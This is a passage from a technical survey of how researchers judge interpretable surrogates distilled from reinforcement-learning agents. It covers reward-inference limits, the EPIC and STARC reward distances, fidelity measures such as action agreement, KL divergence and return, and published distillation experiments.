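Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. For probabilities of 73% and 27%, the left side of the equation is about 1. If β = 1, the left door is worth 1 more than the right. If β = 10, it is worth only 0.1 more. Under this model, mistakes are informative because an agent makes more of them when the actions are closer in value.

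Other ways of choosing remove the link between an action's probability and how much better it is than the alternatives. Many agents take the action they value most, except in a fixed share of steps, when they choose at random to keep exploring. With two actions and a random share of 10%, the agent takes the better action with a probability of 95%, whether it is better by 0.001 or by 1,000. An auditor who assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer a difference in value of about 2.9 in both cases.

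The probabilities cannot show whether a model of this kind is right. A close relative of the Boltzmann model assumes that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and it can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. To see this, set the reward for each action to (1/β) log π(a | s). In this model, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

With the chosen reward and no future value, the sum reduces to the sum of the probabilities, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, so every state has a value of 0 and each action value equals its reward. The model therefore reproduces the auditor's starting probabilities exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a reward obtained from such a model may not be the agent's real one if the agent does not choose actions the way the model assumes.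 The same caution applies when VIPER uses the logarithms of an agent's action probabilities as action values.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that methods that assume a perfectly optimal agent tolerate no departure from that assumption, while methods that assume the Boltzmann model tolerate many departures from it. In those cases, the inferred reward still has the correct optimal policies, although its size may be wrong.

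### Agents that may be irrational

The discussion so far assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its reward, or at least bad at it in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their observer knows the complete policy and the environment, like an auditor with a perfect copy of an agent's actions.

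We can describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward is then compatible with any policy, since the planner might output that policy whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments does not help identify the reward, because for any reward there is a planner that would produce whatever the agent does there.

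Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always follows the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes with a planner that maximises immediate reward. A short program can build either from the policy, and any correct explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy anyway. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity. For example, a Pong agent that tries to win and plans well behaves exactly like one that tries to lose and always picks the worst action for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

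Critics reply that the same argument would also count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could replace these with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people give up on simplicity in physics for this reason. The critics also point out that the absurd explanations are slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the policy. If that program happens to consist of the agent's real goal and planner, the real explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong answers that the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the real one, and that ruling out the absurd cases one by one amounts to specifying the right answer by hand.

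The critics have shown a gap in the proof, but not that the simplest program contains the goal. The dispute matters less for artificial agents, because auditors can often read part of the planner in the code. If a program always takes the action with the highest value estimate, an auditor can rule out that it is trying to minimise those values. An auditor cannot read the planner this way in a network that outputs only action probabilities, or in a decision tree that copies only its actions.

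### Comparing rewards with EPIC and STARC

Researchers who compare two reward functions also have to avoid false alarms from shaping. Gleave and colleagues developed a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The other two terms cancel changes in the potential of s′ and constant shifts. EPIC then calculates ρ, the correlation between the two standard versions, which is unaffected by their scale. It converts ρ into a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

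A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, provided the sampled steps cover those the agents would take. Gleave and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers could study one reward model with interpretability methods and extend some conclusions to others close to it.

EPIC does not cancel redistribution, so it can report a distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. One version fixes a policy, such as choosing at random, and replaces each reward with

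E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of the fixed policy under that reward. The first and last terms add up to the action value, so the whole expression is the advantage, which shaping does not affect. STARC then divides the advantages by their overall size and measures how far apart the results are. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

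Either distance could in principle score a surrogate that estimates action values. A researcher would use the formula above to recover one reward from the agent's values and another from the surrogate's, then compare them. In the two-room example, STARC gives a distance of 0 despite the value error of 8.5, which avoids the false alarm. In the example with three destinations, suppose the user's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's are 3, 1 and 2. For a single choice between them, the advantages over a random choice are 1, 0 and −1 for the user and 1, −1 and 0 for the agent. After scaling, the distance is 1, within a possible range of 0 to 2, although both would choose A.

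In practice, the magnified errors in the recovered rewards would carry over into the score. The score would also depend on values in rarely visited states, where a surrogate may have had little training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a similar objection to EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data. Sampling also adds noise. When Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a robot arm's reward and a shaped version of it, they got about 0.9 instead of 0. Their estimates still put the four comparison rewards in the expected order.

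Neither distance can score a surrogate that outputs only actions. Even a perfect score would not help identify the goal of an agent that acts against its critic's estimates, as the one in the coin game does.

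## Which measures published distillation studies use

Published studies judge surrogates by a few measures, most of which test whether the surrogate acts like the agent. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations across AI and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. It found no standard protocol in the field and no consensus on which metrics to use, so two studies can both report high fidelity while measuring different things.

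### Matching actions

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed an influential definition of fidelity for rules that researchers extract from neural networks. As Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recount, it is the probability that the rules and the network give the same output:

fidelity = P(ĉ(X) = nn(X))

where X is an input, ĉ(X) is the rules' answer and nn(X) is the network's. The probability depends on how researchers draw the inputs, which the formula leaves open.

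For an agent, the inputs are states and the outputs are actions, so action agreement on a sample of states estimates this probability. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) used this measure for SILVER, a method that explains agents with regression models. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same formula for surrogates fitted to every state that an agent visits in 1,000 episodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal) also uses it and reports 97.9% agreement for teams of five simulated drones.

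*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) also reports a more lenient score, top-3 agreement. The term usually means that the agent's preferred action is among the three that the surrogate rates highest. The agent in this study relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. The surrogate, a decision tree, picked the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and its top-3 agreement was 99.9%. On the usual definition, the agent's action was the tree's second or third choice in most of the states where the tree's first choice was wrong. The score doesn't measure whether the tree orders the other actions as the agent does.

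This seems to be as close as distillation studies come to scoring a ranking. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no distillation study that reports a rank correlation between the agent's ordering of the actions and the surrogate's. Such studies are probably rare, although a search this small could have missed some. In related work, *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) uses rank correlation to check a model that predicts returns, but that model ranks candidates for a robot's policy, not the actions available in one state.

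### Matching continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, two models almost never choose exactly the same one, so researchers measure how far apart their choices are. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, built a decision tree from an agent that balances a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. They compared the forces that the tree and the agent chose in the same states, using mean squared error and R².

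R² usually means the share of the variation in the agent's actions that the surrogate accounts for, but some studies use it for a squared correlation. If the agent's pushes average zero and the surrogate always pushes in the same direction as the agent but with half the force, the squared correlation is 1 and the share of variation accounted for is 0.75. Readers therefore need to know which one a study calculated.

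*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) reports the average absolute error as a share of a wind farm's capacity. One surrogate has an error of 0.19, or about 70 of the farm's 370 megawatts. This average does not show whether the errors fall where they lose the most money. In training one surrogate, the researchers gave more weight to states where the agent earned more than a simple price rule would have, but their fidelity scores count every state equally. The training weights also differ from cost-weighted disagreement, which depends on how much the surrogate's deviation from the agent would lose.

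Comparing actions also requires giving both models the same states. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller for comparing the two models' actions moment by moment while each drove separately. Once the two cars have drifted apart, the models may act differently because they face different traffic, even if their policies are the same.

### Matching probabilities

Some agents choose their actions at random according to a set of probabilities. For these agents, according to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly train the surrogate to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

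KL(π‖π̂) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π̂(a | s)]

The KL divergence is 0 if the agent and the surrogate have identical probabilities. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes, as a tree that outputs a single action does. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) instead uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and is always finite. If the agent picks two actions with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the surrogate picks them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the L1 distance is 0.26 and the KL divergence is 0.037.

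Two policies can have a small KL divergence and still have different most probable actions. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 51% and 49%, its divergence from a policy that gives them 49% and 51% is only 0.0008. Its divergence from a policy that gives them 99% and 1% is 1.57, even though both policies make the same action most probable.

*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies the KL divergence to an agent with action values by first converting the values to probabilities with the Boltzmann model. A lower temperature τ (the inverse of β, unrelated to Kendall's τ) gives the best action a higher probability. In the earlier state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives the two best actions probabilities of 52% and 47%. A temperature of 0.1 gives them 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.01 gives the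 best action more than 99.99%. At the lowest temperature, the divergence depends almost entirely on the agent's first choice, so two studies' divergences are comparable only if they use the same temperature on values of a similar scale.

### Matching values and returns

Only some surrogates estimate action values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes trees whose leaves store a value for every action from trees whose leaves store only an action or a set of probabilities. Liu and colleagues (2018) built surrogates that estimate action values. Dahlin and colleagues report that Liu's group measured the mean absolute error and root mean square error of these estimates. Some methods also train surrogates to reduce value errors. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) describes methods that train one part of the surrogate on the KL divergence and another on the squared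 error in state values.

To compare values when the surrogate does not estimate any, Dahlin and colleagues ran both models from the same starting states and calculated the root mean square difference between their returns. One of their tasks was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car loses a point per step and fails after 200 steps. The researchers used 400 starting states, combining 20 positions with 20 speeds.

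They preferred this score to an error in action values because returns reflect what each model does. But the score does not measure how a model gets its return. If both cars fail from some starting state, both get −200 and the error is zero, even if they drove very differently.

A cruder score is the surrogate's average return as a percentage of the agent's. Qian and colleagues use this as their main measure and action agreement as a secondary one, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the agent but not one meant to explain it. Percentages also mislead when returns are negative. The mountain-car agent averaged −154, so a surrogate that never got up the hill, and so averaged −200, would score 130%.

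Bewley discusses a more demanding measure, which compares how often each model takes each action in each state when it is in control. This detects differences in both the actions taken and the states visited. Bewley notes that a perfect match means the two policies are identical, which would give a perfect score on every measure of fidelity. Strictly, this holds only for the states visited, because the comparison excludes states that neither model reaches. Bewley also warns that a closer match does not always improve either fidelity or return.

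The table lists the measures, including cost-weighted disagreement and ranking agreement.

| Measure | Definition | Study | Access to the agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Share of test states with the same action | Qian and colleagues | Its action in each test state | The cost of a mismatch and the order of the other actions |
| Top-3 agreement | Share of test states where the agent's action is in the surrogate's top three | Dmitruka and Freivalds | Its action in each test state | The order within the top three |
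| Ranking agreement | Rank correlation between the two orderings | None known | Its action values or probabilities | How much better one action is than another |
| Closeness of continuous actions | Mean squared error or R² | Al-Tamari and Kadour | Its action in each test state | Whether a deviation matters |
| Divergence between probabilities | KL divergence or L1 distance | *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* | Its action probabilities | The cost of a mismatch |
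| Cost-weighted disagreement | Average return lost through mismatches | Bastani and colleagues | Its action values | Mismatches between actions of equal value |
| Error in action values | Mean absolute or root mean square error | Liu and colleagues | Its action values | Whether the same action comes first |
| Error in return from each state | Root mean square difference in returns | Dahlin and colleagues | Runs from chosen starting states | How each model earns its return |
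| Relative return | Surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's | Qian and colleagues | Its average return | All individual decisions |
| Difference in state-action pairs visited | Divergence between visit frequencies | Bewley (a proposal) | Recordings of its play | States that neither model visits |

### Rare actions

Action agreement can be high even if the surrogate never predicts an important action. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard in 20 of 1,000 test states. A surrogate that never brakes hard but matches the car's action in the other 980 states has an action agreement of 98%.

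The problem becomes visible when each action is scored separately. Recall is how often the surrogate takes an action when the agent does, and precision is how often the agent takes an action when the surrogate does. For hard braking, the surrogate that never brakes hard has a recall of 0 out of 20. A surrogate that brakes hard in 100 states, including the right 20, has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%. Its overall agreement is 92%, lower than that of the surrogate that never brakes hard. With only 20 braking states, one state changes the recall by five percentage points, so a study should also report the counts.

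A search found no distillation studies that report scores of this kind, though such scores would be useful in recent work. One of the agents in the ReShap study takes the same action throughout its recorded play. Every surrogate matches it trivially, and Qian and colleagues rightly call these results uninformative. In the power-grid study, two of the 219 actions dominate. The agent used 149 different actions in the recorded data, but the decision tree has only 100 leaves, each selecting one action, so it cannot choose at least 49 of the actions the agent used. Some of these may be unimportant, because the researchers sampled the recorded actions from the agent's probabilities, but the overall score of 78.3% does not show which ones the tree misses.

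Dahlin and colleagues dealt with this imbalance in training by giving their trees equal numbers of examples of each action. Researchers can also give each action equal weight in testing by averaging recall across actions. The surrogate that never brakes hard would then score 50% if the car could only brake hard or carry on.

Farooq and Iqbal break down their results by situation instead of by action. The drone and the tree disagree in 2.1% of states. Of these disagreements, 68% occur where at least three other drones are within communication range, and only 7% where another drone is close enough to risk a collision. Farooq and Iqbal use this to explain why the trees' safety results carry over well to the original agents. However, the tree's error rate in collision-risk states also depends on how common those states are. If they make up 10% of all states, the tree is wrong in about 1.5% of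 them, but if they make up only 1%, it is wrong in about 15%.

### Which states to test

A fidelity score also depends on which states researchers average it over. Bewley describes three options: the states the agent visits, the states the surrogate visits when it is in control, and states that researchers select as interesting, perhaps because they strongly affect the return or bear on a particular question about the agent.

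The choice of measure matters. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot never goes near the stairs, but its surrogate sometimes takes a wrong turn and ends up there.

| Situation | Action agreement | Share of the robot's states | Share of the surrogate's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 98% | 95% | 50% |
| Crowded corridor | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Top of the stairs | 20% | 0% | 20% |

On the robot's own states, action agreement is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%. On the surrogate's states, it is 0.5 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 71%. If the researchers select only states at the top of the stairs, agreement is 20%.

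All three scores are correct. The first measures how well the surrogate predicts the robot's ordinary work, and the second measures how often the surrogate would depart from the robot's policy if the surrogate were in control. Someone who wants to know whether the robot would drive down the stairs needs the third score, and the first would badly mislead them.

Bewley considers the states an agent itself visits the obvious default for explaining it. Farooq and Iqbal use such states, as does the ReShap study. Dmitruka and Freivalds selected states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit, so their scores do not cover less heavily loaded states. Dahlin and colleagues measured action agreement on a grid of 10,000 combinations of position and speed, so combinations the car rarely reaches count as much as common ones.

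Bastani and colleagues trained their trees on states that earlier versions of the trees had reached. Bewley objects to using such a tree to prove that the agent itself is stable or robust, because the agent may reach different states.

The choice also affects how much access to the agent researchers need. A recording of the agent's play shows only what it did in the states it visited. To score a surrogate on other states, researchers must be able to present those states to the agent. Al-Tamari and Kadour used an intermediate approach for their training data. They added random noise to the agent's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling, and recorded how the agent recovered.

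### When an agent has no action values

Cost-weighted disagreement requires action values. For agents that output only probabilities, Bastani and colleagues substitute log π(a | s). Their justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that get a bonus for randomness. If α is the size of the bonus, an optimal agent of this type satisfies

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / α

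Here Q and V include the expected future bonuses. Using the logarithm as an action value sets V(s) to 0 and α to 1. Neither is a problem for VIPER, which samples states according to the difference between the state's value and its worst action value. V(s) cancels out of this difference, and a constant α scales all the differences equally. However, the resulting differences are not in units of return.

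The important assumption is that the agent's probabilities follow this formula with the same α in every state. Training without the bonus doesn't reward an agent for continuing to choose a slightly worse action, so that action's probability may shrink towards zero even if the difference in value is tiny. Suppose that in a harmless state, such an agent chooses between two almost equal actions with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, whose logarithms differ by 6.9. In a dangerous state that it rarely met in training, its probabilities are still 60% and 40%, whose logarithms differ by only 0.4. VIPER would sample the harmless state about 17 times as often as the dangerous one.

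The logarithms also depend on how far training has progressed. The entropy of the power-grid agent's policy, a measure of how random its choices are, fell from about 5.35 to 1.40 during training. The maximum for 219 actions is 5.39, so the agent began by choosing almost uniformly at random. At that point, nearly all actions would have looked equally good by their logarithms, whatever their effect on the grid.

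Researchers who only need a ranking can order the actions by how likely the agent is to take them, without treating the log-probabilities as values. To measure how much worse one action is than another, they can use the critic that some agents have, which estimates action values. The wind-farm agent has one, and Bruninx and colleagues mention it as a possible source of weights in place of the returns they observed. An observed return only shows how the chosen action turned out, while this type of critic also estimates the values of the alternatives.

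Many other critics estimate only state values. In that case, researchers with a simulator can estimate an action value directly from its definition. They put the agent in the state, force the action, let the agent continue by its own policy, and average the returns over several runs. Doing this for every action takes a lot of computation. In the power grid, ten runs for each of 219 actions in 100 states would take 219,000 runs of up to 6,048 steps each. But to measure how much return the surrogate's mistakes lose, researchers need to test only the agent's action and the surrogate's action in states where the two differ, which takes 2,000 runs for 100 such states. The result is the loss under whichever reward the researchers count, which may not be what the agent pursues.

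## What distillation experiments found when the measures were compared

Some researchers train several surrogates of one agent to match different things, such as its values or its actions, and check which surrogate plays best. Others score the same finished surrogates by several measures. In most of these experiments, surrogates trained to reproduce an agent's action values played worse than those trained to reproduce its actions. The surrogates that played best often copied the agent's actions but used its values to decide which mistakes to avoid. However, nearly all the experiments judge surrogates by their return, and a surrogate can earn a high return without resembling the agent.

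### Three training targets on four Atari games

In an early comparison, *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) distilled deep Q-networks, agents that estimate a value for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. For each game, they recorded a trained agent's play and action values, and trained three new networks on such recordings. The first network learned to reproduce the action values by minimising the mean squared error. The second learned to predict the agent's top action. The third learned to reproduce action probabilities by minimising the KL divergence. The researchers calculated these probabilities from the action values with the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 0.01.

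All three networks had the same architecture as the agent, so the experiment compared only the training targets, and the networks were no easier to interpret than the agent. The test games began from positions that human experts had reached, so a network could not succeed by replaying memorised moves. The table gives each network's score as a percentage of the agent's.

| Game | Agent's score | Trained on action values | Trained on the top action | Trained on action probabilities |
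|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 4,589.8 | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The networks rank in the same order in every game, but the differences are large only in Breakout and Q*bert. In Pong, the network trained on values scored 15.3 and the one trained on the top action scored 15.4. Rusu and colleagues chose their settings, including the temperature, using these same four games, and this may have favoured the network trained on probabilities.

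If the aim is to resemble the agent, a network that gets 155% of the agent's score is no better than one that gets 45%. The networks trained on values came closest to the agent's score in both Freeway and Q*bert. The Q*bert network trained on probabilities scored more than 50% higher than its agent, so it can't have been an exact copy. Scores alone don't show which of the three networks resembled the agent most.

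### Why tiny differences in value decide actions

The Breakout network trained on values failed even though training reduced its squared error. Rusu and colleagues explain that an agent takes the action with the highest value even if the margin is tiny, but the squared error gives tiny margins very little weight. Such margins are common in Atari games because the agent acts many times per second and can usually correct a poor move at the next step, so all the actions in a state have almost the same value. Infrequent rewards have a similar effect.

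Suppose an agent's state values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each state offers two actions whose values differ by 0.02. A surrogate that assigned both actions their average value would have a mean squared error of only 0.0001 and would account for more than 99.99% of the variation in the agent's values. But it would have to choose between the two actions at random, so it would match the agent's choice only half the time.

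A low temperature magnifies these margins. At 0.01, a difference of 0.02 gives the better action a probability of 88% and the other 12%, a gap large enough to matter in training. The probabilities also stay the same if all the values in a state rise by the same amount, so the network only has to learn how the actions compare, not whether the state is good or bad.

Training on the top action magnifies the margins even further, because it treats a choice between almost equal actions like any other choice. Rusu and colleagues warn that this could amplify noise from the agent's own training, which is a good reason to avoid it when the surrogate has to play well. But the noise also affects which action the agent takes, so it matters to someone who wants to know what the agent does.

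### Using values to weight mistakes

VIPER copies actions and uses the values only to decide which states get more training. Bastani and colleagues compared it with DAgger, which counts every mistake equally. They trained decision trees of many sizes on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score.

| Pong score | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
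|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees can be smaller because they need fewer branches for states where the choice of action hardly matters. Smaller trees are easier to read and faster to check by computer. But a reader can't assume that a 127-node tree predicts the agent well in those states, because VIPER gives little weight to matching the agent there.

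VIPER weights a state by its worst action, so all wrong actions in that state count the same. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, instead weighted each mistake by the advantage lost through the particular action the tree would take. Whenever their algorithm adds a question to the tree, it looks for one that reduces the total

Σₛ −A(s, π̂(s))

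over the recorded states, where A is the agent's advantage for the tree's action. This is cost-weighted disagreement on the agent's own path. A second version adds a fixed penalty α for every disagreement, whatever it costs.

Li and colleagues compared these trees with trees fitted to the agent's actions and trees fitted to its action values. They used cart pole, mountain car and Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. They tested six size limits, from 1 to 63 nodes, and averaged the returns over ten runs. The table shows the results for two of these limits.

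| Task and tree size | Agent | Fitted to values | Fitted to actions | Fitted to lost advantage | Lost advantage plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, 3 nodes | 200.0 | 9.3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| Cart pole, 63 nodes | 200.0 | 25.9 | 190.8 | 171.1 | 186.9 |
| Mountain car, 3 nodes | −63.2 | −200.0 | −118.3 | −118.7 | −118.4 |
| Mountain car, 63 nodes | −63.2 | −200.0 | −95.0 | −94.2 | −96.6 |
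| Acrobot, 3 nodes | −102.0 | −500.0 | −85.7 | −83.5 | −82.5 |
| Acrobot, 63 nodes | −102.0 | −500.0 | −85.1 | −86.6 | −82.2 |

The trees fitted to values failed at every size. Their scores of −200 and −500 mean the car never got up the hill and the arm never reached the target. A likely reason is that a small tree has few branches, and fitting it to values uses them to separate good states from bad ones, even where the agent would act the same in both.

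The case for weighting by lost advantage is weaker. Li and colleagues report that their method had the highest return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and size, but they counted the best of its four variants and chose α by the returns it produced. The variant in the last column beat the trees fitted to actions in 11 of the 18 combinations and tied in one. Without the penalty, the method failed badly on small cart-pole trees. The researchers explain that it weights mistakes in the states the agent visits, but a small tree soon reaches other states. The penalty keeps the tree closer to the states the agent visits.

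On two larger tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, the trees fitted to values again came last, but by a much smaller margin. In the fighting game they scored 181.8, compared with 187.7 for trees fitted to actions, 195.2 for the best version of the new method and 194.2 for the agent. Scores varied by 12 to 24 points between episodes, so these differences are modest.

The Acrobot results also show why return is a poor measure of resemblance. The agent scored −102.0, and every tree fitted to actions outperformed it, including a single-node tree, which scored −84.3. The best tree scored −78.6, which is further from the agent's score than the single-node tree's was, yet Li and colleagues present this result as evidence that larger trees close the difference between tree and agent.

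### High returns from poor copies

Li and colleagues also measured resemblance directly, by comparing the states each tree visited in Pong with those the agent visited. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two sets of states have the same distribution. With trees of at most 80 nodes, VIPER's tree earned a perfect score of 21.0 with a discrepancy of 0.3445, and the new method's tree earned about the same score with a discrepancy of 0.0871. When the researchers trained VIPER only on the agent's own play, its tree visited states about as similar to the agent's as the new method's tree did, but it averaged a score of −7.6.

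Standard VIPER therefore does better on return than the version trained only on the agent's play, but worse on the comparison of states. Li and colleagues attribute this to the additional states that VIPER collects when the tree is in control. The agent may never reach some of these states, but they still influence the tree's structure. The comparison of states is also limited, because it covers only which states the two models visit. In this version of Pong, a state consists of a few positions and speeds, so a game in which the paddle narrowly misses the ball may produce much the same states as one in which the paddle hits it.

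Even when a surrogate earns the same return as the agent, the two can differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Bastani and colleagues distilled an agent for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, into a decision tree with 31 nodes. Both the agent and the tree earned the maximum reward of 250. The researchers then used a program that checks logical formulas to test whether the tree could ever lose. The program found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball may get past the paddle.

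The original network did not make this mistake. An auditor who read the tree and relied on the equal returns would have attributed the tree's fault to the network. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and the checker then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This proof doesn't cover the network, and Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have other faults they had no way of finding.

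By contrast, the largest of Bewley's driving trees copied almost every action but crashed more often than medium-sized trees. The crash rate doesn't show whether the largest trees copied the original policies' mistakes or added a few of their own at critical moments. If they copied the policies' mistakes, they would explain the policies better than the medium-sized trees do, even though they crashed more often.

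### Adding fidelity to the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER optimize for reward instead of fidelity. The criticism is only partly fair to VIPER, which assigns no loss to a state where the tree chooses the agent's action. A tree that could copy every action would satisfy both aims. The aims conflict when the tree is too simple to do this, because VIPER then allows mismatches in states where mistakes lose little reward.

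The tree and the agent are more likely to choose different actions on difficult tasks. Liu, Chen and Tan report that VIPER's explanations of the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time in a task from the strategy game StarCraft II where two weak units have to cooperate against a strong one. By their definition, an explanation fails when the tree's rules lead to an action that the agent did not take.

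Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for differences from the return U:

U − η (π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))²

Here π and π̂ are the probabilities that the agent and the surrogate give to an action, and η sets the weight of the penalty. After each round of training, the method keeps the new tree only if it has a better combined score than the old one. The researchers tested FIPE against DAgger and VIPER on three StarCraft II tasks, and measured win rates, rewards and how accurately each tree predicted the agent's actions. They report that FIPE played better and matched the agent more closely.

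Reporting performance and action agreement separately improves on most earlier studies, because readers can see whether a method improves one while worsening the other. But the combined score still rewards a tree for playing well, so if η is small, a tree can make up for choosing different actions from the agent by winning more often. Zhou and Bewley would consider this a fault in a surrogate meant for understanding the agent.

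### Newer work on linear surrogates

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits linear models, which are even simpler than trees and give each feature of the state a weight for each action. Like the method of Li and colleagues, its method combines the agent's advantages with a penalty for differing from the agent. It needs only a fixed set of recordings, whereas DAgger and VIPER must repeatedly query the agent for its actions in new states.

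Dispoto and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that balances a pole by choosing among 100 numbered actions. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, a linear model that only copied the agent's behaviour came close to the agent's return. Adding the advantages raised the average return and made it more consistent across six repetitions. On a version of mountain car with 50 actions, copying alone was enough, which they attribute to individual errors having little effect in that task.

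The pole-balancing task suited the method well because the researchers converted the action numbers into forces with a sine function, so up to four numbers produce roughly the same push. Copying penalises a surrogate for choosing a different number with the same effect, while the advantages show that the choice makes no difference. The result confirms that advantages help when many actions are equivalent, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

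Dispoto and colleagues derive their method from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, but the bound guarantees little in practice. It subtracts the square of the largest difference between the two policies, multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. In the experiments, they weighted the penalty for differences at only 0.01 for the pole and 0.001 for mountain car, so they trained the surrogates on an objective that penalized differences much less than the bound does.

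They also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset. The linear model's weights revealed a simple rule of buying when other traders want to buy more than they want to sell at the best current prices, and selling in the opposite case. The rule is profitable if trading costs nothing, as in this simulation. However, importance scores calculated from the agent itself gave weight to most of its input features.

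The linear model may have captured the core of the agent's strategy, or it may have been too simple to represent the rest. Dispoto and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that the surrogate's profits were satisfactory compared with the agent's. Different strategies can be similarly profitable, so profits can't settle the question. Action agreement would be more informative, especially when the agent's other inputs favour a different action from the simple rule.

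### Value error and return in the same surrogates

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, scored the same surrogates by both value error and return. Their own surrogate, the linear model U-tree, groups the states and estimates action values with a linear formula for each group. They compared it with CART, two versions of a tree method called M5, and two versions of FIMT, which updates its tree after every new example. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors.

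| Surrogate | Mountain car: value error | Mountain car: return | Cart pole: value error | Cart pole: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear formulas | 0.183 | −178.72 | 19.06 | 49.99 |
| M5, constant values | 0.265 | −200.00 | 25.74 | 65.59 |
| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 | 15.97 | 100.52 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | −154.57 | 13.83 | 145.80 |
| FIMT, with filters | 2.760 | −197.22 | 31.78 | 37.25 |
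| FIMT, basic | 3.766 | −190.41 | 43.45 | 42.88 |
| Agent | | −126.43 | | 175.52 |

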